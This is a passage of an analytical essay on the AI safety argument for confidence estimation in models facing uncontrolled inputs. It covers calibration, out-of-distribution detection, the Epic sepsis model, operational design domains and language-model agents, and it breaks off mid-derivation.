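# Why models deployed on uncontrolled inputs are asked to estimate their own confidence: the AI safety argument and its limits

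## The argument, its terms and the safety paper it cites

In machine learning, confidence estimation means attaching to each of a model's outputs a number that should be higher when the output is more likely to be right. A program that sorts chest X-rays might return "pneumonia" with the figure 0.93, and a language model might answer a legal question and put the chance that the answer is right at 70%. Engineers want these numbers for several reasons, some purely economic. Research papers also give a safety reason. Developers have little control over the inputs a model receives once it is in use, and models do badly on inputs unlike their training data. According to this argument, a model should therefore signal which of its answers are most likely to be wrong.

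*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and four colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, is usually cited for this argument. It sets out five research problems about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design. The last problem concerns systems that meet inputs unlike their training data. Researchers developed the confidence argument around image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into categories. They now also apply it to language models and to agents, which are language models that carry out actions such as running code or sending messages.

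### Terms

A trained model is a mathematical function with internal numbers, called parameters, that a computer has adjusted until the function gives good answers on a set of examples. For an image classifier, each example is a picture, written $x$, paired with its correct label, written $y$. Deployment begins when someone uses the model on pictures that nobody has labeled.

Statisticians treat the examples as draws from a probability distribution, which the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines as a function that describes how likely the different outcomes are. The training distribution, which Amodei and colleagues write as $p_0$, produced the training examples. The deployment distribution, which they write as $p^*$, produces the inputs that the model receives in use, and it may change over time. In the X-ray case, $p_0$ reflects the patients, scanners and habits of the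 hospitals that supplied the images, and $p^*$ reflects those of whichever hospitals install the software.

Any difference between $p_0$ and $p^*$ is a distribution shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for each input stays the same: $p_0(x) \neq p^*(x)$, but $p_0(y \mid x) = p^*(y \mid x)$. For example, a new scanner might produce paler images, but the shade of an image doesn't affect whether the patient has pneumonia. If doctors redraw the boundary between two diagnoses, the same image has a new correct answer, so the shift is not only covariate.

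An out-of-distribution input is an unfamiliar one, unlike those the training distribution produces. Researchers disagree about exactly which inputs the term covers. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most reserve it for inputs that belong to none of the model's categories, such as a photograph of a cat given to the X-ray software. Some also count the paler scan, because covariate shift usually lowers performance.

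The standard confidence score comes straight out of the way a classifier produces its answer. For an input $x$ and $N$ possible categories, the network computes $N$ raw scores, $f_1(x), \dots, f_N(x)$. A function called the softmax turns these into numbers between zero and one. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, use a version with an adjustable "temperature"; with the temperature at its ordinary value of one, it reads

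$$S_i(x) = \frac{\exp(f_i(x))}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(f_j(x))}$$

Exponentiating the scores makes them all positive, and dividing by their sum makes them add up to one, so they have the form of probabilities. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 become 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The model's answer is the category with the largest value, and that value, here 0.936, is the usual confidence score.

This top value may not be a good estimate of the probability of being right, because the $N$ values add up to one even when none of the categories fits. Given the photograph of the cat, an X-ray classifier with two categories still divides all of its probability between "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", so its top value cannot fall below one half.

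A language model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment it generates, but this is not the probability that the whole answer is true. *Trust in One Round* (2026) therefore defines the confidence $c(x, y)$ of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ as an estimate of $\Pr(y \text{ is correct})$, given the question, the answer and signals from inside the model. Developers compute it from the word probabilities, sample several answers and check whether they agree, or ask the model for a percentage. Confidence in this sense is narrower than uncertainty, which *Confidence over Time* (2026) extends to questions with several acceptable answers (aleatoric uncertainty) and gaps in what the model has learned (epistemic uncertainty). Unfamiliar inputs are one source of epistemic uncertainty.

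A confidence score $c$ is calibrated when it matches observed accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. Formally, $\Pr(\text{correct} \mid c) = c$ for every value of $c$. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, argue that users can rely on a model's stated confidence only if it is calibrated. In a preregistered study (one whose design is fixed in advance), they found that current language models' stated confidence exceeds their accuracy on average, as people's does.

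Calibration is a property of a set of answers drawn from some distribution, so a score that is perfectly calibrated on $p_0$ may be far off on $p^*$. Even a perfectly calibrated score may not separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a classifier that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help identify the wrong answers.

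Abstention means declining to answer, or passing the input on, because confidence is too low. The fallback is whatever takes over, which may be a person, a simpler system, a safe stop or no answer at all. Suppose the X-ray software reads 1,000 images and gets 100 wrong. A threshold on the confidence score sends 150 images to a radiologist, including 70 of the 100 errors. The software then answers the other 850, a coverage of 85%, and gets 30 of them wrong, an error rate of 3.5%. These 30 are silent failures, because nothing in the output distinguishes them from the 820 correct answers.

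Researchers use confidence scores for two tasks that are easily confused. Failure prediction estimates whether an answer is wrong, for any reason. Out-of-distribution detection estimates whether an input is unlike the training data, whether or not the answer is wrong. A model may diagnose the paler scan correctly even if it is unlike the training data, and may also misdiagnose an ordinary scan.

### How papers state the argument

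Liang and colleagues gave the argument its best-known wording in the introduction to their paper on ODIN, a detector for unfamiliar images. They write that neural networks work well when training and test data come from the same distribution, but that in real applications there is often "very little control over the testing data distribution". They note that recent work had found that networks tend to make high-confidence predictions even for unrecognisable or irrelevant inputs. They also call it "well documented" that classifiers need to be aware of uncertainty when given new kinds of input, and conclude that accurately detecting unfamiliar examples can be practically important for visual recognition.

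In this passage, Liang and colleagues cite experiments for the claim about high confidence on strange inputs, and Amodei and colleagues for the importance of being aware of uncertainty. They give no reference for the sentence about control, presumably because it seemed too obvious to need one. The passage does not mention accidents or harm, so its only connection to safety is the paper by Amodei and colleagues.

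*Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Pan, Niu and colleagues, 2020) reuses the passage almost word for word. The paper is about compressing data to the part that matters for prediction, and unfamiliar images are a side test in it. It changes "testing data" to "test data" and "new kinds" to "new types", and omits both the reference to Amodei and colleagues and the sentence about high-confidence predictions. It keeps the claims that there is little control over inputs and that awareness of uncertainty is important. Without the claim that networks give confident answers to strange inputs, the passage no longer explains why a network's ordinary output is not enough.

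DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, discuss safety explicitly and cite Amodei and colleagues twice. The first citation follows their claim that modern networks have poorly calibrated confidence and are "incapable of identifying" inputs that differ from their training data. As a result, they write, the models fail silently, with high confidence even on nonsensical inputs or under deliberate attack. They cite Amodei and colleagues again when they say that this behaviour has raised "concerns for AI Safety", which have encouraged work on models that can recognise new situations.

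Other papers differ in how strongly they make the claim. The introduction to *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), a large comparison of uncertainty methods, cites Amodei and colleagues for the view that robustness to shifted and unfamiliar inputs is "necessary" for safe deployment. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) makes a weaker claim, that safety remains a great concern when engineers deploy networks in real conditions. It also explains what the confidence score is for, which most introductions omit. With a reliable score, a system could keep its prediction, hand over to a human or to a back-up system with other sensors, or trigger an alarm.

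Some papers make the argument without citing the safety paper. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, begin by noting that a learning system in the real world could receive an input unlike anything in its training and may then behave unpredictably. The introduction to *A Simple Framework to Quantify Different Types of Uncertainty* (2020) argues that classifiers that do not indicate their likely mistakes may cause serious accidents and may also be less widely adopted. The concern with image classifiers continues in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), whose subtitle refers to catching "silent, confident failures".

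Work on language models has shifted the emphasis from unfamiliar inputs to confident errors. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) treats errors as arguably unavoidable and identifies the problem as the high confidence with which models often deliver them. On this view, a confident error on an ordinary question is just as bad as one on an unfamiliar input. The stakes are higher when the model acts, because a user may check a doubtful answer before relying on it, whereas an agent may already have acted on a wrong conclusion. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) raises this risk for automated science, financial analysis and software engineering. Michael and colleagues likewise want autonomous systems to recognize when they are too uncertain to act.

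### Section 7 of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have specified the wrong goal, so that the system does damage while pursuing it or exploits a loophole in its reward. The goal may be right but require too many resources to check often. Or the system may do harm despite having the right goal because of how it learned, either through dangerous trial and error or from training data that left it unprepared. Section 7, on robustness to distributional change, covers this last problem. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a long study from Google DeepMind, restates this classification and applies it to AI assistants. It counts a lack of robustness to distributional shift as a failure of capability and treats the pursuit of wrong goals separately.

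In Section 7, Amodei and colleagues begin with the mistakes people make when they first fly an aeroplane, move to a foreign country or look after children. A key but often rare skill in such situations is recognising one's own ignorance. They want a model trained on $p_0$ and used on $p^*$ to often perform well on $p^*$, and to "know" when it is performing badly so that, ideally, it can act conservatively or ask a human. In practice, this means that engineers must be able to compute some quantity from the model that rises and falls with its errors on $p^*$. They have plenty of labelled data from training but little or none from deployment, so they cannot simply count the mistakes.

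The argument for asking models to estimate their own confidence comes from the need for a model to recognise when it is performing badly. Models need to do this only because they cannot always perform well.

Most of the examples are imaginary. The paper's running example, a cleaning robot, uses harsh chemicals in an office because they worked on factory floors, or it meets its first office pet and tries to wash it with soap. A medical classifier gives a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that it doesn't flag the case for human review. A language model produces offensive text that it rates as harmless with high confidence. An agent that manages a power grid wrongly detects a power shortage in one region, sends more electricity there and overloads the grid.

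These examples differ in what a confidence score would need to prevent the accident. In the medical example, predictions scored below a threshold already go to a human reviewer, and the accident happens because the score is too high to trigger the review. A better score alone would get the patient a second look. The power grid example has no reviewer, so a low score would help only if designers had also decided what the agent should do when it is unsure. They could not assume that doing nothing is a neutral default, because it is also a decision about the grid. In the robot example, the problem is that the pet is new to the robot, and the robot may not have to make any single wrong prediction before it uses soap on the animal.

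Engineers often build safety checks from trained models, such as a vision system that must judge a route clear before a vehicle moves. Amodei and colleagues add that such a check may itself fail silently when real data differ enough from its training data. A confidence score is this kind of check. It comes from the same network as the answer, or from another network with its own training distribution, so a shift in the data that makes the answer wrong can also make the score unreliable.

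Much of the section is a review of statistical tools, and the best known of them shows why the problem is hard. Let $\ell(x, y)$ be the model's loss on an example, say one for an error and zero for a correct answer. Under covariate shift, the average loss in deployment equals a weighted average over the training distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\ell(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\!\left[\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}\,\ell(x,y)\right]$$

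The weight $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$ makes training examples count for more when their kind is more common in deployment than in training. If one kind of image makes up a thousandth of the training data and a tenth of the deployed inputs, each training image of that kind gets a weight of 100, and the estimate depends heavily on a few images. Amodei and colleagues warn that the estimate's variance is very large or even infinite unless the two distributions are close. If a kind of input never occurred in training, there are no examples of it to weight. The covariate shift assumption also can't be tested without labels from deployment, so, as they point out, relying on it could itself lead to silent failures.

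"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" presents as more promising the methods that only estimate a model's error rate on a set of unlabelled inputs from $p^*$. The model may perform very badly on those inputs, as long as the estimated error rate is suitably high. This is in one way easier than making the model accurate, but the methods the paper reviews still need assumptions, for example that certain sources of evidence err independently.

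The proposed experiment is to train a state-of-the-art speech recognition system on a standard dataset and then test it on other material, such as noisy or accented speech. It would succeed if the system's confidence was well calibrated on the new material, even if the transcriptions were poor, and its performance on the original data did not get worse. According to Amodei and colleagues, the systems of 2016 did badly on such tests after training on small datasets and were usually overconfident in their wrong transcriptions. The researchers would have been more impressed by a single method that reliably estimated performance, or bounds on it, across many tasks, including sentiment analysis and computer vision. They also suggest an environment in which an agent has to interpret speech as part of a larger task and respond sensibly to its own estimate of its transcription errors.

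Speech is a convenient test bed, but an earlier section of the paper gives speech systems as an example of software that only makes recommendations to people and so has relatively limited potential to cause harm. Success in the experiment would show that a model can stay calibrated under a shift, but not that calibration prevents accidents.

### The citation and its source

Section 7 of the paper by Amodei and colleagues has no measurements of overconfidence, although ODIN's phrase "well documented" suggests that they had collected evidence. The section contains an argument, a set of hypothetical cases and a parenthesis in which they report that some of them "have personally observed" confident errors while training speech recognisers. The later remark about noisy and accented speech also has no figures.

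In fairness, Liang and colleagues use the citation to support the claim that it is *important* for classifiers to be aware of uncertainty. An argument is the right kind of support for a claim of importance, so "well argued" would have been accurate. In the preceding sentence, they cited experiments for the factual claim that networks give confident answers to strange inputs.

DeVries and Taylor's citations support some of their claims better than others. Confident errors had raised concerns about AI safety, and Amodei and colleagues are the natural source to cite for this. But DeVries and Taylor also describe networks as "incapable" of identifying unfamiliar inputs, which is stronger than what Amodei and colleagues claim in section 7, that models *may* perform poorly and wrongly assume that they perform well. The description is also hard to reconcile with an observation by Hendrycks and Gimpel,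 on which Liang and colleagues had built ODIN, that a well-trained network tends to assign higher softmax scores to familiar examples than to unfamiliar ones. That tendency may be too weak to rely on, but it shows that networks have some ability to tell the two apart. DeVries and Taylor also include deliberate attacks among the situations in which networks fail silently, whereas Amodei and colleagues list attacks under security, a related topic that they leave to others.

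*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* also states the claim more strongly than the safety paper it cites, calling robustness "necessary" for safe deployment. Section 7 of the safety paper makes a softer and slightly different claim, that better ways to detect failures, together with statistical assurances about how often they will happen, seem "critical" to building safe and predictable systems.

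The goal of the research also narrowed. Amodei and colleagues wanted models that do well under shift, estimates of the error rate on a whole new population, and a sensible response once a shift is detected. ODIN and its successors detect single unfamiliar inputs, which is a reasonable part of the problem to work on separately. But a system could meet part of the original goal without flagging any images. It could report that its error rate at a new hospital was probably 30%, which might be reason enough to switch it off there. And even a detector that correctly flags every unfamiliar image doesn't show how the model performs on the images the detector lets through.

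None of this refutes the argument, but it does mean that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* supports the claim that the problem matters and offers very little support for the claims about how models behave or what confidence scores can do. Those claims need their own evidence.

### The four premises

Assembled from these sources, the argument has four premises.

1. Developers do not control the inputs that a deployed model receives.
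2. On unfamiliar inputs models make more errors, and their ordinary output does not show it.
3. A confidence score can single out those errors, even on inputs that nobody foresaw.
4. Someone or something can act on the flag in time, so that harm falls.

The conclusion is that developers who deploy a model on uncontrolled inputs should give it a confidence score and act on that score, because this makes deployment safer.

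The introductions each give only part of the argument. Liang and colleagues assert that deployed models receive uncontrolled inputs and give evidence that models answer strange inputs confidently. Their experiments aim to show that a score can identify such inputs. Corbière and colleagues describe handing the decision to a person or a back-up system. Section 7 of the safety paper comes closest to the full argument, with a medical example in which an unexpected input leads to a case that the reviewer never sees.

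A little arithmetic shows how the premises depend on one another. Let $n$ be the number of harmful errors that would otherwise pass unnoticed, $r$ the share of them that the score flags, and $a$ the share of those flags on which somebody acts in time and to good effect. The number of harmful errors averted is then

$$n \times r \times a$$

from which one must still subtract the cost of false alarms. Premises 1 and 2 together say that $n$ is large, premise 3 that $r$ is well above zero, and premise 4 that $a$ is too and that the false alarms do not eat up the gain. In the X-ray example $n$ was 100 and $r$ was 0.7. If the radiologist gets to only half of the flagged errors before treatment begins, the score averts 35 of the 100. Because the quantities multiply, an excellent detector cannot make up for a fallback that never works, and the most attentive radiologist can do nothing about errors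 that arrive without a flag.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. A camera that inspects a single product on a factory line, under fixed lighting, receives few unexpected inputs, and its developers control most of what it records. Premise 2 fails for a model that performs well on new kinds of input, which is what Amodei and colleagues wanted. It also fails for a model whose ordinary scores already drop whenever it errs, which is easier to achieve.

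Premise 3 can fail even where inputs are not especially unusual. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) compared the confidence that 34 language models reported on correct, incorrect and unsafe answers. The more accurate models were no less confident on the questions they got wrong. Supplying clean evidence with the question reduced dangerous overconfidence in all 34 models, but it did so because they gave fewer unsafe answers, not because they reported lower confidence in their remaining errors. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), the five models tested did not lower their confidence or abstain as they should have, even when the researchers explicitly introduced uncertainty into clinical cases. This is a problem for a hospital, where errors matter a great deal and a doctor is available to review doubtful cases, because the confidence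 score does not identify which cases need review.

Premise 4 fails when there is no good fallback or the fallback comes too late. Amodei and colleagues concede that asking a human may not be possible in time-critical situations. Gabriel and colleagues observe that an assistant that ends the conversation may be acting safely with one user but abandoning another who is in distress.

Confidence scores have other uses in engineering even if a premise fails. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several for language models, including deciding when to look something up, when to call a tool and which of several models should handle a question. A company that sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model needs a score that ranks answers fairly well on its ordinary traffic. Premise 3 is much more demanding because it requires the score to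 work on inputs that nobody foresaw.

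## Whether developers control what a deployed model sees

Like Liang and colleagues, Shafaei and colleagues state the first premise in one sentence, without a reference. That sentence covers several different situations. The world may change after training. A customer may install the model somewhere new. Users choose what to type, say or photograph, and adversaries choose inputs to cause trouble. An agent may also create an unfamiliar situation through its own earlier actions. Developers can address most of these situations, though in different ways, and the evidence for them is uneven.

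### How inputs escape control

The best-known case of the world changing around a deployed model is a sepsis alert at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, offers a model that scores patients' risk of it and alerts staff when the score is high. The hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first Covid patient. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, blame spurious alerts caused by changes in the hospital's patients, which altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. If they are right, this was more than a covariate shift, because a fever that used to suggest a bacterial infection now often had another cause, so the correct answer for the same readings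 changed.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% between three weeks before the first Covid case and three weeks after it. Total alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. The hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could explain the higher share. The model's inputs changed a great deal, but Wong and colleagues did not measure its accuracy, so their figures don't establish whether it got worse.

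The case also fits the argument for confidence scores less well than it might seem. Nurses complained about the number of alerts and the hospital paused the alerts, so nobody needed a confidence score to notice the problem. The nurses would have had much less to report if the model had stopped alerting.

Models also go out of date without a pandemic. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, researchers trained a sepsis model on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 later patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than it did in its own period. Finlayson and colleagues list other causes that no developer could prevent. A software update may change how a hospital's records define a variable, or a celebrity's diagnosis may bring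 in worried patients with few symptoms.

Epic's model also shows what can happen when a customer installs software somewhere new. According to the review *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems*, researchers who tested it on patients at a large American hospital found it substantially worse than its developer had claimed. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that it caught 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct. The new setting may not fully explain the gap, since the developer may have measured performance more generously. Comparisons between hospitals are better evidence of the setting's effect. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study that used more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals to investigate why the model does better in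 some places than in others.

Users can supply unfamiliar inputs without meaning any harm. Shafaei and colleagues give the example of someone speaking another language to an English phone assistant, which produces an English sentence usually unrelated to what the person said. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* warns that even large language models can get worse abruptly when the input switches to a different language or to highly specialised jargon.

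For inputs that an adversary chooses, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recall Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft designed to learn from its conversations. Less than a day after its release, a group of malicious users had taught it to produce racist posts, and Microsoft had to shut it down. These users controlled more than Tay's inputs, because whatever they typed also became training data. Bloomfield and Rushby think Microsoft should have anticipated this, since engineers can often predict such hazards by asking what a badly behaved person would do in the same position. (It is a separate question what anyone can guarantee when an opponent picks the inputs, and so is misuse in which the model competently does what a malicious user wants.)

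An agent's deployment distribution depends partly on its own actions. The scans that reach an X-ray classifier depend little, if at all, on its earlier diagnoses, but an agent that deletes the wrong file will next meet a folder without that file. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes how an early mistake can put an agent in situations unlike those it learned from, making further mistakes more likely. Suppose an agent had an independent 1% chance of error at each step. It would complete 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time, because $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. If the chance of error rises only after the first mistake, the agent will still complete 37% of runs without an error, but the other runs will go much worse.

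*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) looked for this pattern in failed runs on three agent benchmarks. From reading annotated runs, the researchers estimated that agents were building on their own earlier errors in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text simulation). In one run, an early note left out which objects the agent had already visited, and so did all its later notes. The researchers caution that judging whether a step in these tasks was correct is subjective, so the percentages are rough.

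Long runs can also collapse suddenly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens (words or word fragments). Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that fell into a "meltdown" loop from which it rarely recovered. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, but the collapses had no clear correlation with how full that window was, so running out of memory doesn't seem to fully explain them. The agents may have encountered situations unlike those in their training, but the test does not establish that.

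### The contract

Near the end of Section 7, Amodei and colleagues use the idea of a contract from software engineering to explain why a mismatch between training and deployment matters. The contract for a sorting function is that if the input is a list of numbers, the output is the same list in order. A programmer can check whether the input meets that condition. Most trained models have an unwritten contract, under which they are guaranteed to perform well only if the training and deployment distributions are identical. Amodei and colleagues call this contract "extremely brittle" and say that its condition is difficult to check and rarely met in practice.

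The condition is rare because any of the changes above would break it. It is hard to check because it concerns whole distributions, and no single X-ray can show that $p^*$ differs from $p_0$. An engineer would have to compare samples from the two distributions, with few or no labels from deployment and before some of the inputs that matter have arrived.

A model may still work when its contract no longer holds, in which case the hospital has lost only the assurance that it would. Premise 1 alone therefore does not give a reason to expect errors, so the argument needs premise 2 to supply one.

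Amodei and colleagues want systems with weaker contracts that are easier to reason about. For example, a model might need its training and deployment distributions to match only in specified respects. Or engineers might let a system pursue its goal only while a known, cautious policy could still bring it to a safe state. Engineers can also make the existing contract easier to keep by limiting where the system operates.

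### Control as a design choice

Developers have more control over a model's inputs than the first premise suggests. A company that makes automated vehicles decides where and when they drive. Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to car safety, where it means the conditions under which an automated driving system is intended to operate safely, usually including weather, geography and time of day. The European aviation safety agency has adapted the definition for machine-learning components in aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that limiting the domain leaves engineers less to prove. Driving is easier on a motorway or in a traffic jam than on city streets, so engineers may show only that a system is safe on the motorway and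 require it to disengage elsewhere.

European product law has a similar idea, the intended purpose. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 defines this as the use the manufacturer states in the label, instructions and promotional material. The AI Act of 2024 defines it similarly and explicitly includes the context and conditions of use. A manufacturer can therefore offer software only for adult chest X-rays. But a hospital could still run a child's X-ray through it, so the AI Act's risk management rules for high-risk systems also cover reasonably foreseeable misuse.

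Filters can enforce some of these limits. The X-ray software could read the patient's age from the image file and reject children, and a phone assistant could identify the language before transcribing. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a medical advice system has no need to query its underlying language model about how to make chemical weapons, and its designers should make sure that it can't. They argue that engineers can anticipate the hazards of a system built for a specific function because they know that function and the system's surroundings. With a general-purpose model, engineers would have to consider everything that anyone might ask of it.

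I think this objection is largely right. Developers lack control over inputs partly because of a commercial decision to sell one model for many uses, though papers present it as a fact about the world. But designers can restrict inputs only so far. Dario and colleagues say that in most cases engineers use machine learning because nobody can fully specify the domain. If a company could write down what every pedestrian looks like to a camera, it would not need a trained model to find them.

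### Noticing when the system leaves its domain

Restricting the domain protects people only as long as someone or something notices when the system leaves it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) points out that safety claims hold only inside the operational design domain, and that in a complex environment it is not simple to tell when the system is outside it. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a vehicle that leaves its domain undetected might still be able to drive but no longer be able to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over and stopping. If something then went wrong, whether it stopped safely could depend on luck. If the rules require humidity below 90% and the air is close to that figure, a vehicle may leave its domain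 and return many times without detecting it.

Engineers therefore treat it as something they must prove that a vehicle can detect when it leaves its operational design domain. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) considers automated trucks that drive between freight hubs. To show that a truck poses no unreasonable risk when it leaves its domain, engineers have to show that it measures the relevant conditions correctly and recognises when those measurements mean it has left. They can also claim that leaving the domain leads to a minimal risk manoeuvre. One relevant condition is heavy snowfall. The risk rises if the truck fails to detect it too often, so the paper suggests tracking how often this happens after the trucks enter service. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) reports that researchers have been turning the operational design domain from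 a fixed description into something the vehicle monitors as it drives.

The system as a whole therefore still needs a way to detect the snow, but the model that steers the truck does not have to do it. A separate sensor, a weather service or a dispatcher might do it instead. Bloomfield and Rushby want a dedicated detector to recognise which conditions the vehicle is in. They insist that engineers must be able to vouch for the detector, but they consider its task rather simple and think it might be possible without AI. Shafaei and colleagues likewise separate the decision to reject an image from the decision about what it shows, and allow a different model to make each. Lack of control over inputs is thus a good reason to monitor them, but it does not by itself give a reason to ask the model how confident it is.

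There is reason to ask a model for its confidence when an unfamiliar input falls inside the permitted domain. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the domain, and checking the car's location would normally be enough to rule it out. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the model may not have learned it because only a few training images contained it. The developers' choice of training settings may also have left the model unable to recognise another sign. No map or rain sensor can detect these gaps. Detecting them requires comparing the image with the training data or examining how the model responds to it, and a confidence score is one way to do that.

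Designers can narrow the gap by collecting training data that represent the whole domain, as safety authorities recommend. They can't easily close it, because they specify the domain in terms such as weather and speed, while the model receives pixels. Dario and colleagues note that the boundary of the specified domain need not match the boundary in pixel space.

### What counts as unfamiliar to a language model

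A photograph of a cat is clearly unfamiliar to an X-ray classifier, but it is much harder to say what would be unfamiliar to a language model trained on much of the public internet. The training data almost certainly contains every common word. Most long prompts are exact word sequences that did not appear in it, yet models handle many of them without difficulty, so a new sequence alone can't make an input unfamiliar. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) says that training on such broad and varied text has made the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs "blurry". Outsiders usually can't settle the question by checking the training data, because most leading developers do not publish it.

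Researchers have found ways around this problem, but the workarounds show how serious it is. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a model from scratch, one character at a time, on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. The researchers then put a single typo into a chosen percentage of the words. Since they expected the original stories to contain no typos, they could treat the typos as unfamiliar to the model and control how many there were. This worked only because they knew everything the model had read.

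*OODBench* (2026), a test for models that take both pictures and text, estimates how far a set of unusual images overlaps with the training data of open models. It concludes, at the 95% confidence level, that the overlap is no more than 5% for at least 90% of these models. The paper uses this result as a premise in an argument about closed models, but that argument depends on closed models having similar training data, which outsiders can't check.

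One could conclude that the notion of an unfamiliar input is no longer useful here. We can't test the claim that models do badly on unfamiliar inputs if we can't tell which inputs are unfamiliar. We may also be tempted to call an input unfamiliar because the model got it wrong, which would make premise 2 true by definition and therefore uninformative.

Other researchers think the problem remains in a different form. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) says that even very large models "remain fundamentally bounded by their training data". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues more specifically that broad training covers more kinds of input, but the task, the tools or the safety rules may still change while the words remain ordinary. Suppose an assistant that has read thousands of database manuals is allowed to change a company's live database. Each instruction may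 look familiar, but the assistant may never have had to work under that company's unwritten rules. A model may also look robust because a benchmark resembles its training data, and still fail when its goals or its way of interacting with people change. Once deployed, its own behaviour also affects what it sees next. The book therefore compares robustness in such models to monitoring a dynamical system rather than certifying a fixed classifier. The comparison suits long agent runs, in which errors create new situations.

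I find this second view more convincing about where the danger lies, but it implicitly changes the definition of an unfamiliar input. The term now means an input that arrives under conditions unlike those in which anyone has trained or tested the model for the task, rather than one unlike anything the model has read. The new definition has a practical advantage, because a customer can compare a planned use with published tests without seeing the training data. But a detector that measures how unusual a text is may miss a change in conditions, as it would with the ordinary instructions to the database assistant.

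Designers can also choose which domain a model should handle and check whether inputs fall within it. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* uses a small second model to track how a language model's internal activity changes from layer to layer, and to score how far an input departs from a chosen domain. The method needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs. A company could apply the same idea to an assistant that should discuss only insurance claims. Checking whether a message is about insurance is much easier than checking whether anything like it occurs on the internet.

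### How much of the premise stands

For a narrow classifier, the premise is true in a weaker form than the introductions suggest. Developers and hospitals can control the type of scanner, the part of the body and the age of the patients, often with a simple filter, but not slow changes in the population or in what the inputs mean. For example, a filter that checked whether temperature readings were valid would have accepted every fever in April 2020, even though COVID-19 had changed what a fever was likely to mean.

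A vehicle's operator can choose the route, the hours and the weather at departure, but has much less control over the weather an hour later and almost none over what other people do on the road. The premise that developers don't control what a deployed model sees therefore still holds inside the operational design domain. When the vehicle leaves that domain, the operator has to detect that it has left. Ordinary sensors can do some of this detection, so it depends only partly on the model's own confidence.

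The premise holds almost entirely for a general-purpose assistant. Its developer may filter out some topics, but people use it for tasks the developer never considered, and when it acts as an agent it also creates some of its own inputs. The developer still controls the assistant's tools and permissions, and can withhold those that would do the most damage in a strange situation. But the developer can't predict which situations will be strange, and has no settled test for whether the assistant is in one.

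## Why models can be confident and wrong on unfamiliar inputs

Uncontrolled inputs cause accidents only if a model handles some of them badly and its output gives no warning. Premise 2 is that both conditions hold. The second may seem stranger. A classifier's confidence score may rise, rather than fall, when an input looks like nothing in the training data, and a model with a single number as its input is enough to show why.

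### Extrapolation in a model with one input

Suppose a program looks for pneumonia using one measurement, $x$, of how cloudy a lung appears. In the training data, healthy lungs cluster around $x = -1$ and infected lungs around $x = 1$. The two groups are equally common, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For such data, the best possible classifier gives "pneumonia" a raw score of $2x$ and "no pneumonia" a raw score of zero. The softmax turns these into a confidence in pneumonia of

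$$c(x) = \frac{e^{2x}}{e^{2x} + 1}$$

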